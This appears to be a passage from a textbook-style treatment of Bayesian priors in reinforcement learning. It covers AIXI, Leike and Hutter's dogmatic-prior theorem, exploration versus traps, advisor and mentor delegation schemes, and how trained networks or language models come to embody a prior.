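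In 2000, Marcus Hutter used this prior to define AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run exactly. AIXI takes a weighted average of all these environments' predictions, updates the weights by Bayes' rule and follows the policy with the highest expected reward. The hidden variable from the earlier construction is here the program that generates everything the agent observes. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior, although others may do better in particular environments.

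The weights depend on the programming language, just as the answers from a uniform prior depend on how the designer divides the states. K(ν) is smaller in a language that makes ν easier to write. But if a translator between two languages takes c bits, the length of the shortest program changes by at most c. When the universal prior predicts a computable sequence of 0s and 1s, the number of mistakes is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's program length, so changing the language raises this bound by at most the same multiple of c.

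That result relies on the predictor seeing the next symbol whatever it guessed. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

### How a bad universal prior traps an agent

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI has no comparable protection against a bad choice of language. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is its average discounted reward. Their argument runs as follows:

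1. A prior counts as universal if it gives every computable environment a positive weight and the weights add up to at most 1.
2. Take any universal prior whose weights a program can approximate from below, and call its weighted mixture of environments ξ. Mixing ξ with any one environment in the class, in suitable proportions, gives another universal prior.
3. Choose any computable policy π, however poor. Some environment ν in the class behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but pays 0 for ever once the agent takes any other action.
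4. Make a new prior with weights on ν and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small positive number.
5. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every observation the same probability. No evidence can change the ratio.
6. Departing from π is worth 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most ε / (1 + ε), which is less than ε.
7. Therefore, as long as the agent expects π to be worth more than ε, its best action is always the one that π prescribes.

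Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, the agent departs from π only if it expects π to earn almost nothing. The theorem holds even when the prior includes the true environment, since every computable environment keeps a positive weight.

For example, an agent might be in one of two environments, and in both, obeying a fixed policy gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Departing from the policy gives a reward of 1 on every later step in the open environment and 0 in the trap environment. If the agent assigns probability p to the trap environment, its expected reward per step is 0.5 for obeying and 1 − p for departing. Waiting doesn't help, because obeying reveals nothing about which environment the agent is in.

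| Prior probability of the trap | Value of departing, per step | What the agent does | Its belief after a million steps in the open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | Departs at once | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | Obeys for ever | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | Obeys for ever | 0.99 |

An agent that starts at 0.51 in the open environment loses half the available reward forever and never learns that it was wrong. In the tiger problem, an agent that started 99% sure of the wrong side could recover if it listened about nine times. The much smaller error here is permanent because the agent's prior keeps it from taking the only informative action.

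The agent's calculations are correct. If the trap really occurs in 51% of such environments, obeying is the better policy. But while it obeys, the agent observes nothing that would show whether that figure is right.

The result depends on the trap being permanent. Suppose instead that departing loses the agent only one step's reward in the trap environment, and it can then go back to obeying. With discount factor γ, departing once is worthwhile whenever p is below 1/(2 − γ), which is 95% for γ = 0.95 and 99% for γ = 0.99. An agent with γ close enough to 1 will therefore test almost any suspected trap it can recover from. Leike and Hutter note a matching exception to their result. In fully observed environments where the agent can always return to every state, a Bayesian agent whose horizon keeps growing eventually acts optimally.

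### What follows for AIXI

Leike and Hutter consider a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and a policy π that gets every third bit right. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow π, and so do worse than random guessing, because AIXI expects to be punished later if it deviates. This fails only if the agent considers nothing beyond the next reward.

They also consider the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which is a policy's expected reward under a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. If AIXI has a dogmatic prior, it can come arbitrarily close to the lowest score on a measure that uses a different prior. For some universal prior, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

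*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to classes of environments that don't include the mixture ξ itself. For each environment in the class, it adds prior weight to another environment that behaves the same while the agent follows π but penalizes any deviation from π.

One reply is that these priors come from contrived programming languages, and that a natural one would not favour such environments. Leike and Hutter agree that their languages are unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural language for this purpose. In 2010, Markus Müller looked for a stable ranking of languages by how easily they simulate each other, and found that none exists.

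Requiring short translators to and from a standard language doesn't settle the matter either, because someone has to choose the standard. The requirement also wouldn't exclude every dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter show that running the ordinary language on the dogmatic one takes about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, which is only 7 when ε = 0.01. Translating in the other direction takes more bits, but the number depends mainly on how complicated the policy π is, and a poor policy can be very simple.

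The theorem proves that bad universal priors exist, but it does not show that a reasonable designer would choose one. It still refutes a common argument for universal priors, which is that enough experience will correct any bias in the choice of language.

### Forcing the agent to explore

If a Bayesian agent explores too little, its designer can make it explore more. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that draws one environment at random from its current belief, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, then draws again. The paper proves that the agent's expected shortfall from the best possible value, measured from its current situation, tends to zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends this remedy for dogmatic priors.

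In the example with two environments, an agent that gives the trap a probability of 0.9 draws the open environment one time in ten. On average, it first departs from the policy on the tenth draw, and it has a 0.5% chance of still following the policy after 50 draws. If the true environment is the open one, the agent earns the full reward forever after it departs.

In the trap environment, the agent departs just as surely and earns nothing from then on. This still counts as success under the theorem, because every action is equally good once the agent is in the trap. Leike and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that such an agent has to explore every trap, in case one contains hidden treasure.

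If a share q of environments contain the trap, the exploring agent averages a reward of 1 − q per step in the long run, while an obedient one averages 0.5. Exploring is better only if q is below one half, and the prior was supposed to represent how likely the trap is. Forced exploration therefore replaces a prior that may overestimate the risk with a policy that always takes it.

Exploration can lose a lot of reward even without traps. In another of their examples, one lever always gives a reward slightly below 1, and one of n others gives exactly 1 while the rest give 0. If there are 100 others and the sure lever gives 0.995, an agent that always pulls the sure lever loses 0.5 over 100 steps compared with always pulling the best one. The sampling agent tries about 50 levers before it finds the best one, and loses about 50.

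Stronger long-run guarantees require even more exploration. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a 2021 proof that any agent guaranteed to become optimal in all these environments must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

### Traps and outside help

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a pair of environments much like the "Heaven or Hell" problem to show why no algorithm can solve this alone. The safe action in one environment is fatal in the other, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of them, and its loss there grows in proportion to the length of the run.

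Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps or the environment resets after each episode. Kosoy objects that neither assumption suits surgery or spacecraft control if no simulation captures all the details that matter. Kosoy instead lets the agent hand some decisions to an advisor, who supplies the missing knowledge.

The agent starts with a uniform prior over N hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and how the advisor would behave in it. The agent then repeats these steps:

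1. Draw a hypothesis from the current belief and find its best policy.
2. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, take it. Otherwise, let the advisor choose.
3. Update the belief on what the advisor did and what happened.
4. Discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, and draw a new one at regular intervals.

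The advisor must never enter a trap and must take a best action with at least some minimum probability. It can be a poor guide in other respects.

In the example with the open and trap environments, suppose the advisor departs from the fixed policy 20% of the time in the open environment and never in the trap. The agent first draws "open", so it would depart, but the advisor would never do so in the trap environment, so the agent delegates. If the advisor departs, the agent knows it is in the open environment. If the advisor follows the policy 20 times in a row, the probability of the open environment falls from 50% to about 1%. The agent can therefore learn which environment it is in from the advisor's choices, without anyone testing the trap.

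Kosoy proves that the share of reward lost tends to zero as the agent's horizon grows. The upper bound on this loss shrinks with the fourth root of 1 − γ, so reducing it tenfold requires a horizon 10,000 times as long. The bound also weakens as N grows, and it covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. Plaut and colleagues, whose method allows infinitely many states, note that Kosoy's agent can eventually outperform a mediocre advisor, while theirs is guaranteed only to approach its mentor's performance.

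Ebtekar and Cohen deliberately use the mechanism behind the dogmatic prior. Their agent's prior allows for rewards as low as a large negative number −L, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent has experienced good rewards, it becomes reluctant to try anything new. To keep it from getting stuck, trusted mentors take over whenever its expected return falls too low, and also at random times that become less frequent. Over T steps, the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor on at most roughly T^(2/3) steps.

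### When the true environment is missing

All these guarantees assume that the prior gives the true environment some probability. Kosoy's later research agenda, *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, questions this assumption because an agent with limited computing power can consider only environments simple enough to simulate, and the real world isn't one of them.

Even AIXI's prior covers only computable environments. AIXI itself is not computable, so the prior excludes any environment that contains another AIXI. The same difficulty arises for any two agents that try to model each other completely. If Alice simulates Bob, who is simulating Alice, the calculation never ends.

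As with a missing starting state, Bayes' rule can't add an environment that the prior left out. At best, the agent can settle on an environment in the prior that makes similar predictions. Kosoy lists several research directions for this problem, including one in which the agent plans for the worst case over a set of environments instead of relying on a single one.

### Priors acquired in training

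Many agents have no explicit prior. Suppose designers train a neural network with memory on many environments, without indicating which one it is in. If environment i makes up a share w(i) of the training runs, then its share of the runs with history h is proportional to w(i) · P_i(h), the same formula as the Bayesian update at the start of the section. The action with the best average result after h is therefore the one that a Bayesian agent with prior w would choose.

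Pedro Ortega and colleagues made this argument in 2019. In 2020, Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues compared trained networks with exact Bayesian solutions on small prediction and gambling tasks and found the two behaved almost identically.

The training mix therefore acts as b0. Suppose an agent trains on tiger problems in which the tiger is on the left 85% of the time. If training succeeds, it will listen until "left" leads by two reports or "right" leads by four, which is the best plan for any prior on "left" between 76% and 91%. Someone who saw only those two thresholds could infer that range but not the 85% figure. If the tiger is equally likely to be on either side once the agent is in use, this plan returns 4.09 on average, compared with 5.16 for the best plan under even odds.

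Training can also produce a dogmatic agent. If 60% of the training runs contain the trap from the earlier example, the best policy is to obey forever. An agent that has learned this policy will keep obeying in a world without traps, where nothing it sees will prompt it to change. Its designers can correct the error by changing the mix of training runs, but they have to notice it themselves.

The equivalence assumes that the network has enough memory and that training finds the best policy, and it covers only histories that occur in training. An exact Bayesian update is undefined after an observation with probability 0, but the network still produces some action, which the training distribution doesn't determine.

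For large networks trained on varied data, no one can write down w. Ebtekar and Cohen cite work from 2024 and 2025 on the bias of these networks towards simple explanations, and treat AIXI as an idealisation of it. Kosoy thinks it is plausible that systems such as transformers, the networks behind most language models, already learn as if from a universal prior limited to environments that are practical to compute. This is a conjecture, and even if true, it wouldn't be enough to determine which simple environments a particular network favours.

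### Asking a language model for the prior

A designer can also use a trained model's knowledge to write an explicit prior for a separate planner, as in the method of Six and colleagues described earlier. People can read and correct such a prior, unlike the one implicit in a network's behaviour.

The earlier cautions about human experts and omitted starting states apply here too. Asking the model 40 times also can't replace logging 40 starts, because the answers all come from the same training and show how much the model's guesses vary, not how often each start occurs.

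The model's answer, like an expert's, is safer to use if it counts as only a few imaginary observations, because a log of real starts can then soon outweigh it. With no log, the agent's first actions depend entirely on the model's guess.
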